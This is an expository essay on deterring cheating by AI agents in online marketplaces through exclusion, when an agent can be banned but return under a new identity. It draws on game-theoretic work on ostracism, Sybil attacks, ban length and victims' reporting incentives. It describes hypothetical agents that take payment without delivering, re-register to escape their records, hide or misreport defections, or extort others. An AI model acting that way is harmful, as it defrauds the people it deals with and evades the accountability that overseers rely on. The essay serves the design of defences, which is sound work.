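# Excluding defectors when AI agents can return under new identities

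## Repeated dealings, exclusion and replaceable identities

Ostracism, or exclusion, is the refusal by all or most members of a group to deal with a member who has cheated. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) traces the word to the broken shards on which Athenian citizens voted to expel people they thought a threat to the state. Professions still use the sanction when they disbar a lawyer or take away a doctor's licence. It works because the excluded person keeps the same face and legal name. AI agents have no face to recognise. They are programs, most of them built on large language models, that plan and act on behalf of a person or an organisation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that they already carry out transactions between organisations, mostly without continuous human supervision.

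Suppose an agent on an online marketplace offers to clean and label data. A customer pays in advance, and the agent delivers nothing. The customer complains and the marketplace bans the account, but within the hour the same software is back, offering the same service under a new name with an empty record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of the choice such an agent faces. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly and earn a fee, or it can take part of the value they have entrusted to it and start again from a lower standing, under a new identity if necessary.

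People were returning to groups under new identities before AI agents could. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) retell a 1998 report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. She left when the group found her out, then turned up in several others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another. In both her case and the agent's, the question is when a group can still deter cheating by excluding cheats if they can return as somebody else.

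### The game

The usual model of a dealing in which either side could cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other will do. To defect is to take a gain at the partner's expense, as the agent did when it kept the money and sent nothing. Friedman and Resnick use these payoffs, which the table gives for the player choosing the row:

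| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

One more value completes the game: a player who has no dealing in a round earns 0.

In either column, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. A player who expects only one round should therefore defect whatever the partner does. Two such players each get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

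The prisoner's dilemma fits the marketplace only loosely. When the customer pays first, only the seller has a chance to cheat. Friedman and Resnick concede that some of their examples are not pure prisoner's dilemmas, but they keep the game because it shows the choice between cooperating and defecting so starkly. The game also fixes the gain from cheating, whereas in the model of Gatta and colleagues that gain grows with the agent's reputation, since customers hand more money to an agent they trust.

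Now suppose the dealings repeat, and after each round a player stays active with probability w, the continuation probability, and otherwise leaves for good. If w is 0.9, an active player can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − w) = 10 rounds, counting the present one. If everyone cooperates with players who have never defected, and never cooperates with those who have, steady cooperation is worth an expected 10. Defecting now brings 2 and nothing in later rounds, so a defector gains 1 in the present round but loses an expected 9 afterwards.

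Friedman and Resnick describe the same process at the population level. In each period, a share α of the players leaves and an equal number of new ones arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. In the running example, α = 1 − w = 0.1, so in a market of 100 players, ten leave and ten arrive every round. Because there are always honest newcomers, a cheat who returns under a new identity can pass as one of them.

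The calculation depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. If two players know that they will deal exactly twenty times, neither can punish a defection in round twenty, so both defect in it. Cooperating in round nineteen then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen wrote their paper to see what ostracism could do about this.) A constant w avoids the problem, because another round is always likely. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A player who expects everyone else to defect earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so general defection is also self-sustaining.

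### Who punishes, and how

The comparison of 10 with 2 assumed that everyone refuses to deal with the cheat. If only the victim refuses, and the market pairs its 100 players at random, the cheat would meet that victim about once in 99 rounds. It expects to stay for only ten, so losing one customer barely reduces its expected gains. Under group punishment, players who lost nothing also refuse the cheat, which puts the whole expected 9 at risk unless the cheat can return, without losing anything, as a newcomer, meaning an identity with no record.

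*Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005), a survey of networks whose users supply one another directly, calls the two arrangements direct and indirect reciprocity. Under direct reciprocity, a user considers only how the other party has treated that user. The file-sharing system BitTorrent works this way, and the method suits long sessions between the same pair. Indirect reciprocity suits large populations in which the same two parties seldom meet twice, but it relies on second-hand reports, and users can conspire to make false accusations or give false praise.

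In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) developed a theory of group punishment by extending the analysis of repeated games to players who keep changing partners. In one of Kandori's arrangements, each player carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, which the community updates systematically. The label has to stay attached to the player, but a player who opens a new account leaves it behind.

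A group can also punish a cheat by retaliating, with members continuing to deal with the cheat but defecting each time. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen present ostracism as an alternative to such retaliation. In their model, members vote before every round, and a single vote expels a member, who sits out one round and may then rejoin. Being outside is worse in their model than belonging to a group in which everyone defects. In the running game both give a payoff of 0, so exclusion takes away only the gains from cooperation. Retaliation could in principle lower a cheat's payoff to −1, but only if the cheat kept cooperating while the others defected, and few cheats would stay in the group under those conditions.

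A fine takes something from the offender but lets dealings continue. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh propose that fines and corporal punishments serve to restore cooperation between offender and victim, rather than to enforce group norms, as scholars have often assumed. Fining requires something to seize, so a ban is the natural punishment for a stranger whose assets nobody can reach. But a ban also loses the group a trading partner, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen stress that this loss can make the threat of a ban hard to believe.

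### Foresight and copying

Repeated-game models, like those discussed so far, assume that players work out in advance what they would lose by defecting. The players' strategies form an equilibrium if no player, knowing the rules and the value of w, could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In an evolutionary model, players don't need this foresight. Each follows a fixed strategy, and the strategies that earn more spread because others copy them. With software, an operator can copy a strategy literally, by duplicating whatever configuration made money last month.

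A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival strategy T, either S earns more against S than T does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against T than T does. A few players using T then cannot spread through a population that uses S.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose everyone in a market cooperates and shuns cheaters, and we add one player who cooperates with everybody, including cheaters. As long as there are no cheaters, this player earns exactly what the others earn. Nobody gains by switching strategies, so the equilibrium holds. But unconditional cooperation isn't at a disadvantage either, so it can spread by chance, and once enough players adopt it, a cheater can profit at their expense.

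What an exclusion rule has to do depends on how its drafter models the agents. Agents with foresight may behave well from the first day if they believe the ban will be enforced. If strategies spread by copying, the ban has to keep reducing cheaters' earnings until operators stop copying them. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) relies on both mechanisms. It proposes a kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run. The AIs would have reason to guard the corporation's money and computing power, and corporations that guarded them badly would run out of both and disappear.

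### Identity, agent, model and operator

The marketplace banned an account. With a human trader, that would usually have identified the cheater, because the account, the conduct and the responsibility for it all belong to one named person. With an AI agent, these divide into four separate things.

The registered identity is the account name, cryptographic key or registry number that other parties see, together with any record attached to it. The running agent is a model plus its instructions, tools, memory and credentials. The underlying model is the trained network, which thousands of unrelated agents may share. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is accountable for it. Some authors call the operator the "principal".

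Otsuka and colleagues divide the running agent further, into the configuration (the instructions, persona and permitted tools) and the process that executes it. They note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and that an attacker can tamper with the instructions or steal the credentials without changing the model.

In the opening case, the ban applied only to the registered identity, and the running agent, the model and the operator all came back. An operator can also keep a well-regarded account but swap the model behind it, so that customers rely on a record another agent earned. Banning the model would shut out every honest agent built on it. A ban on the operator targets whoever decided to register again, but it works only if someone can find out who that is. An identity may not even have an agent behind it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless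 Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains under ERC-8004, a public standard for registering agents, and found that only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file and a declared service.

Policy documents have begun to make similar distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that establish which agent did what and on whose behalf, and divides the work among model developers, agent builders and deployers. The operator is closest to the deployer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), some researchers propose identifiers that distinguish between two conversations with the same model, though such schemes are at an early stage.

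Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each act of an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They argue that the law needs both, because even a careful operator cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, and sanctioning the wrong AI will not deter the one that misbehaved.

Their distinction determines whose future w describes in the running game. An operator may start an agent for one job and shut it down afterwards. That agent has almost no chance of a next round, while its operator may have hundreds. If the operator decides how its agents behave, w should reflect how long the operator expects to stay in the market. If the agent decides, the potential loss of 9 matters only to the extent that the agent gives weight to its successors' earnings.

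### Re-registration and Sybil attacks

Re-registration, which much of the literature calls whitewashing, means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Feldman and Chuang explain that it works because other users cannot tell the returning cheat from a genuine newcomer. Renaming an account is not enough if its feedback carries over to the new name, as it did on the auction site eBay when Friedman and Resnick wrote. But an eBay user could leave the feedback behind by registering again with a new email address.

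In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at once and appears to be many independent parties. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for networks that protect data by storing copies on several machines. If one machine poses as five, all the copies may be on that machine, which leaves the data unprotected. Douceur distinguishes the entity, here the machine, from the identities it presents, which are all that a distant party can perceive. On a marketplace, one operator could similarly use twenty accounts to praise its own agent or accuse a rival.

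An agent can re-register to escape its record using only one identity at a time, while a Sybil attacker uses several at once to pass as independent parties. A defence against one can fail to stop the other. Douceur considers a test in which every identity must solve a hard computing puzzle at the same moment, but judges it impractical on a large scale. The test would limit how many identities a single machine could maintain at once. It would do little against a machine that drops one identity and takes up another, because all its computing power would be free for the next puzzle.

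Gatta and colleagues therefore model only the abandoning of identities and leave the manipulation of ratings as an extension. A patient cheat can combine the two by building up a second account while still trading with the first. When the first is banned, the cheat can continue as a veteran, an identity with a record of past dealings, instead of starting again as a newcomer.

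## Setting the penalty when identities are fixed

Suppose for now that nobody can change identity, so a ban lasts as long as the group wants it to. In the running game, where w is 0.9, a permanent ban then costs a cheat an expected 9 in later rounds, against a gain of 1 now. For any value of w, the expected loss is

w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w)

A permanent ban deters cheating when this loss is at least 1, that is, when w is at least 0.5. Below that value, a player expects less than one further round, so even a permanent ban takes away less than the player gains by cheating now.

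If the group catches every cheat, the ban can be much shorter. One round of exclusion reduces the cheat's expected earnings by 0.9, slightly too little to deter cheating. Two rounds reduce them by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough. Two rounds also suffice against an agent that cheats again each time the group lets it back in. It earns 2 in every third round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − 0.9³), or about 7.4, compared with 10 for an honest agent. With one-round bans, it could cheat every other round and earn an expected total of about 10.5.

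Longer bans make up for two things that the calculation has left out. The group may never learn of the defection, and the outcast may find work elsewhere. Let d be the probability that the group detects a defection, u what an outcast earns per round outside the group, k the number of rounds the ban lasts, and g the gain from defecting. The ban deters if

d × (1 − u) × (w + w² + … + wᵏ) ≥ g

The table gives the thresholds for w = 0.9 and g = 1. Those in the third column apply if outcasts earn nothing elsewhere, and those in the fourth apply if the group detects every defection.

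| Length of ban | Expected loss if caught | Lowest chance of detection that deters | Most an outcast can earn per round elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.9 | Even certainty is too little | Even 0 is too much |
| Two rounds | 1.71 | About 58% | About 0.41 |
| Permanent | 9 | About 11% (1 in 9) | About 0.89 |

If an outcast can earn 0.5 a round elsewhere, a permanent ban reduces its total payoff by only 4.5, so the group has to catch at least two in nine defections instead of one in nine. The chance of detection also depends on victims reporting defections truthfully, and *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim may prefer not to.

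For software agents, the outside option may be the harder limit to meet. An agent banned from one marketplace can offer the same service on another. If the second marketplace has nine-tenths as much business, u is 0.9 and even a permanent ban with perfect detection fails. Marketplaces could lower u by honouring one another's bans, if they can tell they are dealing with the same agent.

The thresholds are also sensitive to w. At w = 0.8, a defector loses 4 from a permanent ban, so the group must detect one defection in four. At w = 0.6, the defector loses 1.5, and the group must detect two in three. If the agent decides whether to cheat and expects to run for only a few jobs, a designer who uses the operator's w will badly overestimate the penalty.

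The running game fixes the gain from defecting at 1, but it can be larger in practice. A permanent ban cannot deter a theft worth more than nine ordinary rounds, and customers tend to hand the largest sums to the agents they trust most. A marketplace could therefore cap the size of a single job.

### Whether members will carry out the threat

The inequality assumes that members will refuse the cheat when the time comes, but they may have good reasons not to. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open with a parable about a tribe whose hunters share their meat with everyone, including those who skip the hunt and fish for themselves. As a result nobody hunts, until the elders order the tribe to banish anyone who skips the hunt to the wilderness. The next day a man named Uurguu stays away. He points out that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow, and that everyone will eat more if he does, so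 the tribe should "let bygones be bygones". To his astonishment, the tribe expels him at once.

The same argument applies to a marketplace that issues its own bans, because it earns fees from every seller it keeps. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that cooperation can survive with exclusion even when everyone knows which round will be the last. The argument seems strongest in that case, because knowing the last round is enough to destroy cooperation in the ordinary repeated game.

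In their model, every player follows a strategy called Banishment. A player cooperates in every round except the last, defects in the last, and votes to expel anyone who has just broken the strategy. Failing to vote against a defector counts as breaking the strategy, and so does failing to vote against a player who failed to vote.

Suppose a group plays twenty rounds with the running game's payoffs and no discounting, but being outside the group is unpleasant in itself and gives −1.5. In round twenty everybody defects and gets 0, however many members are present, so the others lose nothing by expelling a defector just before that round. This makes the threat of expulsion believable. A player tempted to defect in round nineteen would gain 1 but then get −1.5 instead of 0 in round twenty, so it cooperates. In earlier rounds the group does lose something by expelling a member, but that loss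 is spread over everybody, whereas a member who spares the defector will be expelled next, and its payoff will fall from 1 to −1.5.

For the proof to work, a player must lose more by being outside than by cooperating, which is why the example used −1.5. In the running game, an outcast gets 0, the same as a member of a group in which everyone defects, so exclusion from round twenty is no punishment. Players therefore defect in round nineteen, and cooperation unravels as before. An open marketplace is probably like the running game. A closed consortium that gives its members something just for belonging, such as cheap computing power, would be more like the tribe. With a constant w there is no last round, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find that a slightly altered Banishment works there too if players are patient enough.

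The finite version is fragile, as they acknowledge. In the last vote, members are indifferent about expelling a cheat. If voting lowered their payoff at all, they would not vote, and the threat of expulsion would fail in the last vote and then in each earlier one. If expelling someone raised their payoff, they would expel members who had not cheated. The proposed remedy is "a little morality", a small satisfaction from expelling a wrongdoer, which turns Banishment from one possible equilibrium into the only one. Altruism has the opposite effect, because altruists are reluctant to expel anybody.

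The group in this model consists of the same named players from start to finish. Because nobody joins later, an excluded player can't pass as a newcomer, and the others recognize it when it returns after a round.

*Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) offers another answer to Uurguu. When everyone can see every dealing, the defector does penance by cooperating with its next partner while that partner defects, and then everyone goes back to normal. With the running game's payoffs, the partner earns 2 instead of 1, so it has no reason to let the defector off. The defector earns −1 instead of 1, an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a single round of penance is enough to deter defection, although a single round of exclusion is not. The defector also does better by submitting, since refusing only postpones its return to cooperation. If only the two parties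 see a dealing, pairs can secretly forgive each other, which weakens the penalty, but Ali and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of cooperation becomes proportionally negligible as the community grows. Under public monitoring, the next partner has to know who owes the penance, which again requires a lasting identity.

People expel others more readily than the selfish players in these models do. In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) put 128 students into groups of sixteen. In each of fifteen periods, every student divided ten experimental dollars between a private account and a common one, and each dollar in the common account paid 0.2 to every member. A contributed dollar therefore returned 3.2 to the group but only 0.2 to the contributor. Economists call this a public goods game, and it extends the prisoner's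 dilemma to many players.

In some sessions, members could vote to expel someone after every period except the last. If half the members voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group with smaller endowments. A successful vote cost each person who cast it 25 experimental cents, plus a share of whatever the expelled person would have contributed later, which Cinyabuguma and colleagues put at about 2.83 experimental dollars. Fully selfish players who knew one another to be selfish would never have accepted that cost, but the students did, and they voted against the lowest contributors. Contributions fell from 67 to 8 per cent of endowments without expulsion. When expulsion was possible, contributions in the same sessions began at 83 per cent and rose to nearly 98, and they reached 100 in groups playing for a second time. They collapsed in the final period, when no vote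 could follow.

That collapse suggests that fear of expulsion had sustained the contributions. The penalty was large. A student who kept all ten dollars gained 8 dollars in that period, but expulsion cost about 20 dollars in every remaining period, because expelled students earned about a fifth as much as members. Cinyabuguma and colleagues caution that the result may depend on these values. Each student also kept one randomly assigned letter as a name throughout, so nobody could escape the vote by changing names.

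Language-model agents may not share this readiness to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game among four simulated players who could pay to fine one another. In the original human study, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Some models punished the more generous players, although one with 32 billion parameters punished the less generous. This is only indirect evidence about exclusion, because the punishment rules differed from those in the human study and players were fined rather than banned. Still, if a designer leaves enforcement to a vote among agents, they may not use it as the students did.

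Members might also expel others too eagerly, or for the wrong purpose. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe a two-round game in which six players each earn 100 a round from desirable behaviour and 25 from following a bad custom. If the players expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, and an outcast loses 150 in the second, everyone follows it and ends up with 125 instead of 200. One of their examples is a wage that employers hold at its customary level. Among agents selling the same service, the custom could be a minimum price.

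They also warn that the model does not suit competing sellers. A tribe loses a hunter when it expels someone, but a seller who gets rid of a rival gains customers. The difficulty in that case is preventing undeserved bans, which is a reason not to let sellers vote on their competitors.

### When excluding pays the excluder

Banishment requires players who can reason back from the last round to the first. If operators instead copy whichever configuration earned most last month, punishment survives only if punishers keep earning at least as much as everyone else, and in most evolutionary models they do not. A lone punisher among defectors spends its money fining everyone around it and ends up poorer than they are, so punishment never spreads. Where punishers are already common, members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others (second-order free riders) avoid the expense and earn more.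 They gradually displace the punishers until too few remain to stop defectors from returning.

In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2012) found that exclusion can overcome both problems, because shutting out a defector leaves more for everyone else. They model groups of five playing a public goods game once. Each contributor puts in 1, and the game triples the pot and divides it equally. A contributor therefore gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, a net cost of 0.4. An excluder also contributes, and pays a small cost for each defector it keeps from sharing the pot.

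In a group with four defectors, a single excluder contributes 1, the pot grows to 3, and the excluder keeps all of it after shutting out the others. Its profit is 2 minus four times the cost of an exclusion, while the defectors get nothing. If each exclusion costs less than 0.5, the excluder earns more than the defectors and its strategy spreads, even in a population that otherwise consists of defectors. A lone punisher in the same position would lose 0.4, not counting the cost of fining the defectors.

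A cooperator who leaves the excluding to others does better than an excluder in the same group. But an excluder's group always contains at least one excluder, itself, whereas cooperators sometimes land in groups without any, where defectors exploit them. Averaged over all groups, excluders earn more than plain cooperators as long as excluders are not too common and a few defectors keep appearing. With a cost of 0.03 per exclusion, Sasaki and Uchida's formulas imply that excluders can keep defectors from spreading when as little as about 4.5 per cent of an otherwise cooperative population are excluders. If a few new defectors keep appearing, the excluders' share settles at around 63 per cent.

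These results require exclusion to have a low cost and detection to have none. In a group of n players, where each contribution is c and the pot is multiplied by r, the cost of an exclusion must stay below (r − 1)c/(n − 1). This limit is 0.5 for the group of five and, with the same multiplier, about 0.04 for a group of fifty. If excluders bear a cost to identify defectors, cooperators who don't exclude anyone displace them, and full cooperation is no longer stable. If each excluder can remove only one defector, a few excluders cannot spread in a population of defectors.

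Sasaki and Uchida's model doesn't require anyone to recognise an excluded defector later, because each group plays only once and exclusion takes effect before the members divide the pot. A defector who came back under another name would face exclusion again. This is useful when identities are replaceable, but it depends on catching the defector before it gets paid. In the opening case, the customer paid first and discovered the cheating afterwards. An escrow service, which holds the payment until the work has arrived, would be closer to the model.

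Players also gain less from excluding others in the running game, which has no common pot. A player who refuses a known defector gets 0 instead of −1, which is reason enough to refuse. But the player gains nothing by refusing an outcast who would now cooperate, which was Uurguu's situation.

### How late is too late

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) removes two of Sasaki and Uchida's assumptions. In its model, groups of five play the public goods game repeatedly, for ten rounds on average (w = 0.9). Monitoring the group lowers an excluder's payoff by 0.1. At a set round, excluders expel every defector, which lowers their payoff by a further 0.4 for each defector expelled. The defectors keep what they have already gained.

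The result depends on when the excluder expels the defectors. Suppose again that a lone excluder is in a group with four defectors, and expels them in round eight. For the first seven rounds it gets back 0.6 of each contribution, and for the last three it keeps the whole tripled pot. After subtracting its ten contributions and the costs of monitoring and expulsion, it is left with 1.5. In a population of defectors, almost everyone else earns 0, so the strategy spreads. If it expels them in round nine instead, it is left with −0.9, and the strategy dies out.

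If excluders expel defectors in round eight or earlier, the population cycles. Excluders displace defectors, then cooperators displace excluders because monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, and once few excluders are left, defectors spread again. Averaged over a cycle, plain cooperators are the most common type, and their share is highest when expulsion is immediate. With expulsion in round nine, everyone ends up defecting. In simulations of 100 players who occasionally changed strategy at random, early expulsion kept the population mostly in states with many cooperators and some excluders.

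A marketplace is at risk of the cycle after a long period without cheating, because monitoring then looks like a waste of money and operators who stop paying for it do better for a while.

Delay has a similar effect on agents with foresight. Suppose w is 0.9 and a cheat in the running game can defect on one cooperating partner after another until a permanent ban takes effect. If it cheats for six rounds, it gains an expected 4.7 but loses 5.3 in later cooperation, so it would have done better to stay honest. If it cheats for seven, it gains 5.2 and loses only 4.8. The group therefore has to impose the ban within six rounds to make cheating unprofitable.

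Liu and colleagues assume that excluders identify all defectors without error and that expelled defectors stay out for the rest of the game. They leave readmission to future work. No new players join a group during the game, so an expelled defector can't return under a new identity.

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions*, studied a milder method without expulsion. After the first round, a randomly chosen organiser tries to invite only the cooperators back for the remaining rounds. It identifies a cooperator with probability p and lets a defector in with probability 1 − p. For groups of five and a tripled pot, they report that defectors take over with two expected rounds and p at 0.01, cooperators and defectors coexist with five rounds and p at 0.6, and everyone ends up cooperating with six rounds and p at 0.8.

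An organiser of this kind has to recognise the players who behaved well, not those who did not. If agents could change names between rounds, a defector would gain nothing by doing so, because the organiser would not invite anyone with an unfamiliar name, including honest newcomers.

### Who gets in

A group can also apply its standards when admitting members. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) simulated 100 players who formed new groups of about five in each round. Each player had a public score, which rose by one when the player contributed to the group and fell by one when it did not. Each also had a minimum score that it required of fellow members. The simulations began with a population of defectors and ran for 10,000 generations, with successful strategies spreading by imitation.

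Cooperation never evolved when anyone could join a group, even though players could inspect the group and stay away from it. Staying away protects the player who does so but leaves the defectors in the group. Cooperation did evolve when a candidate had to satisfy the strictest member, which amounts to unanimous admission, or meet the average of the members' standards. Both rules worked best when contributions brought a high return. Requiring only one member's approval failed because a single lenient member could let a defector in.

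Nakamaru and Yokoyama found the unanimous rule in use on the Japanese island of Sado. A woman there told them about a savings club she had joined with seven or eight other elderly women. New members can join only if all the current members agree. Members of such clubs pay into a pool at each meeting and take turns collecting it. A member who collects early and then stops paying ruins the club. Such a member is like the agent in the opening case, which took payment and delivered nothing.

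The simulated groups had far more information about their candidates than most marketplaces have. Everyone knew each player's score, which stayed with that player for a whole generation of ten rounds, whether or not any group admitted them. A player with no history had a score of zero, better than a known defector's. Nakamaru and Yokoyama also didn't model rejected players looking for another group, so u is always 0 in their model.

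Walking away from a defector helps cooperation a little even if players cannot recognise the defector when they meet again. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, analysed such games, in which the members of a broken-up group return to a common pool and form new groups at random. Pairs of cooperators stay together while other pairs separate, so cooperators spend more of their time with one another. Breaking up every mixed group works best, even if the defectors are the ones who leave.

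But a population in which everyone defects remains stable, and the best alternative is a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Křivan and Cressman give a formula for the prisoner's dilemma in which players leave any partner who defects. Under that formula, with the running game's payoffs, the mixture is possible only if two cooperators can expect to play more than nine rounds together. They would expect ten if the chance of separation after each round were 10 per cent.

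## Getting defections reported and choosing how long to exclude

In a market of 100 agents paired at random, the 98 agents outside a deal do not see whether one side cheats. They can refuse to deal with a cheat only if the victim tells them, so the chance of detection, d, depends mostly on whether victims report. Ali and Miller show that a victim who thinks ahead may prefer to keep quiet, even though the victim has lost money and complaining takes little effort. They also show that a permanent ban removes the main reason to report.

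### Ann, Bob and Carol

Their example has three people, each of whom deals separately with the other two. Each pair meets at random times, on average λ times per unit of time, and everyone discounts future payoffs at rate r. At a meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other partner's by a + a². If both choose the same effort, each gets a. A partner who shirks while the other works gets a + a², so the gain from cheating is a². Unlike in the running game, the partners choose how much is at stake, and the highest effort they can sustain measures how well a punishment works.

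Nobody outside a pair sees when the partners met or what happened. Before choosing their efforts, two partners can tell each other about past dealings, leaving things out if they wish but not making anything up.

With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, all future dealings with one partner are worth ten times as much as a single dealing. If only the victim punishes, Ann gains a² by cheating Bob and loses 10a, so she stays honest at any effort up to 10 (in general, λ/r). If everyone had to disclose everything and both partners shut out a cheat for good, Ann would lose 20a, and the three could sustain an effort of 20, or 2λ/r.

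In practice, Bob chooses what to tell Carol. Even if he always told her the truth, Ann might reach Carol before he did and cheat her too. This weakens the threat and lowers the highest effort at which Ann stays honest to about 13.2.

Suppose the three work at that level, Ann cheats Bob anyway, and Bob then meets Carol, who has heard nothing. If he tells her, they both drop Ann. Each then has only the other left to lose, so they can sustain an effort of 10, which is worth 10 to Bob now and 100 later, or 110 in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at 13.2, and by shirking Bob gets 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. He therefore does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol himself.

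Bob will tell the truth only if a + a² is at most 110, which means an effort of 10 or less. Any two of the players could have sustained that effort without the third. Ali and Miller's first theorem extends the result to larger groups: under permanent exclusion, no player can expect to do better than under victim-only punishment. When the group expels Ann for good, Bob loses "social collateral": he no longer risks her business by cheating Carol. This gives him a reason to lie even though he has no wish to protect Ann and no fear of her.

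In the running game, where stakes are fixed, this means that permanent exclusion works only if each pair would have cooperated without it. Pairs in a market of 100 would not have, because the same two members seldom meet again. But the proof relies on an extreme case in which every member but one has cheated the same victim, since an equilibrium requires players to report honestly even then. Few victims in a large marketplace will ever be in that position, and a victim with dozens of honest partners left has a lot to lose by cheating one of them. The theorem is probably a better guide to a consortium of four or five firms whose agents deal with one another constantly.

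Rewarding victims for reporting has a limited effect. If the partner who hears the report pays the reward, the reporter still cannot get more from that relationship than the best terms the two could have enforced by themselves. Both parties could instead publish their accounts at the same moment. If Ann expects Bob to reveal that she cheated, she loses nothing by admitting it, and Bob can reason about Ann in the same way. But both would prefer to hide it, so they will stay silent if reporting is even slightly burdensome or if the rules let one of them report first.

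### What readmission changes

If the group will eventually let Ann back in, Bob can look forward to dealing with her again. He would become an outcast himself if he cheated Carol, and he might still be one when Ann returned. He therefore has a reason to tell Carol the truth and deal honestly with her.

In Ali and Miller's model of temporary exclusion, each player has a public clock that rings at random, and the others forgive a guilty player when that player's clock rings. The player doesn't have to show any sign of having changed. This arrangement can do strictly better than permanent exclusion if

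r < 2λ(n − 3)

where n is the number of players. The condition holds if players are patient enough or the society is large enough. With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, four players suffice. If they were so impatient that r was 5, it would take six. Three players can never meet the condition, although Ali and Miller construct a different equilibrium for three, in which a guilty player earns forgiveness through the kind of penance described earlier.

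The theorem's proof shows only that players can sustain slightly more effort than under victim-only punishment, and Ali and Miller describe the gains from choosing the best rate of forgiveness as modest. An equilibrium in which offenders work for nothing might achieve much more, but they found it hard to extend beyond three players.

In an online appendix, Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion has no advantage over victim-only punishment if the group forgives everyone at once. Bob could then cheat Carol and return to good standing at the same time as Ann. A marketplace should therefore time each ban separately and avoid general amnesties.

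A shorter ban is also a weaker threat, so more victims have to report for it to deter cheating. With w at 0.9, a permanent ban deters if about 11 per cent of victims report. A ten-round ban, from which a cheat loses about 5.9, needs 17 per cent, and a five-round ban, from which a cheat loses about 3.7, needs 27 per cent. Shortening a permanent ban to ten rounds is therefore worthwhile if the reporting rate rises from 10 per cent to 20, but not if it rises only to 15. No theorem gives the actual rise in reporting, so a marketplace would have to measure it.

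### When only one side can cheat

Ann and Bob could each cheat the other, but in the opening case only the agent could cheat, because the customer had already paid. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, show that the reporting problem is largely solved when only one side can cheat.

They model a market in which each buyer deals repeatedly with each seller, and traders on the same side also meet to exchange news. If payment and delivery happen simultaneously, both sides can cheat, and permanent exclusion again does no better than victim-only punishment. If the buyer pays first, he gains nothing by underpaying, because the seller can respond by delivering nothing. Sellers can then trust a buyer to pay whether or not he has other relationships to lose. They treat him the same whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie. Permanent exclusion therefore supports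 as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even though nobody can check the reports. The same holds if the seller delivers first and only the buyer can cheat.

eBay went through this change. Ali and Miller cite research on the site from before buyers paid through PayPal, when either side could cheat and each rated the other. The two-way ratings were unreliable and failed to discipline traders. Once payment went through PayPal, buyers no longer needed ratings, and eBay kept only the ratings of sellers.

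A marketplace whose customers pay in advance can therefore set the length of a ban to deter defection, without worrying that a long ban will stop victims from reporting. But this holds only if buyers and sellers are different parties. A trader who does both is in Bob's position, because it can hide what it knows when it buys and exploit others' trust when it next sells. Agent platforms allow agents to do both. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an early draft of the registration standard, states that an agent may act as client, provider and validator at once.

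Buyers may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, or threaten to complain unless they get more than they paid for. Ali and Miller cite work by Barron and Guo in which such extortion can destroy cooperation altogether. Extortion works best when the buyer can commit to the threat in advance, and a software agent with published instructions might be able to do that more easily than a person.

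*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether language-model agents report defections. In each dealing of its game, one agent decides whether to give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b, so only the giver can cheat. Agents then swap roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice. The recipient can send everyone a message about the giver. In theory, truthful messages can sustain cooperation if agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, but cooperation collapses if recipients lie.

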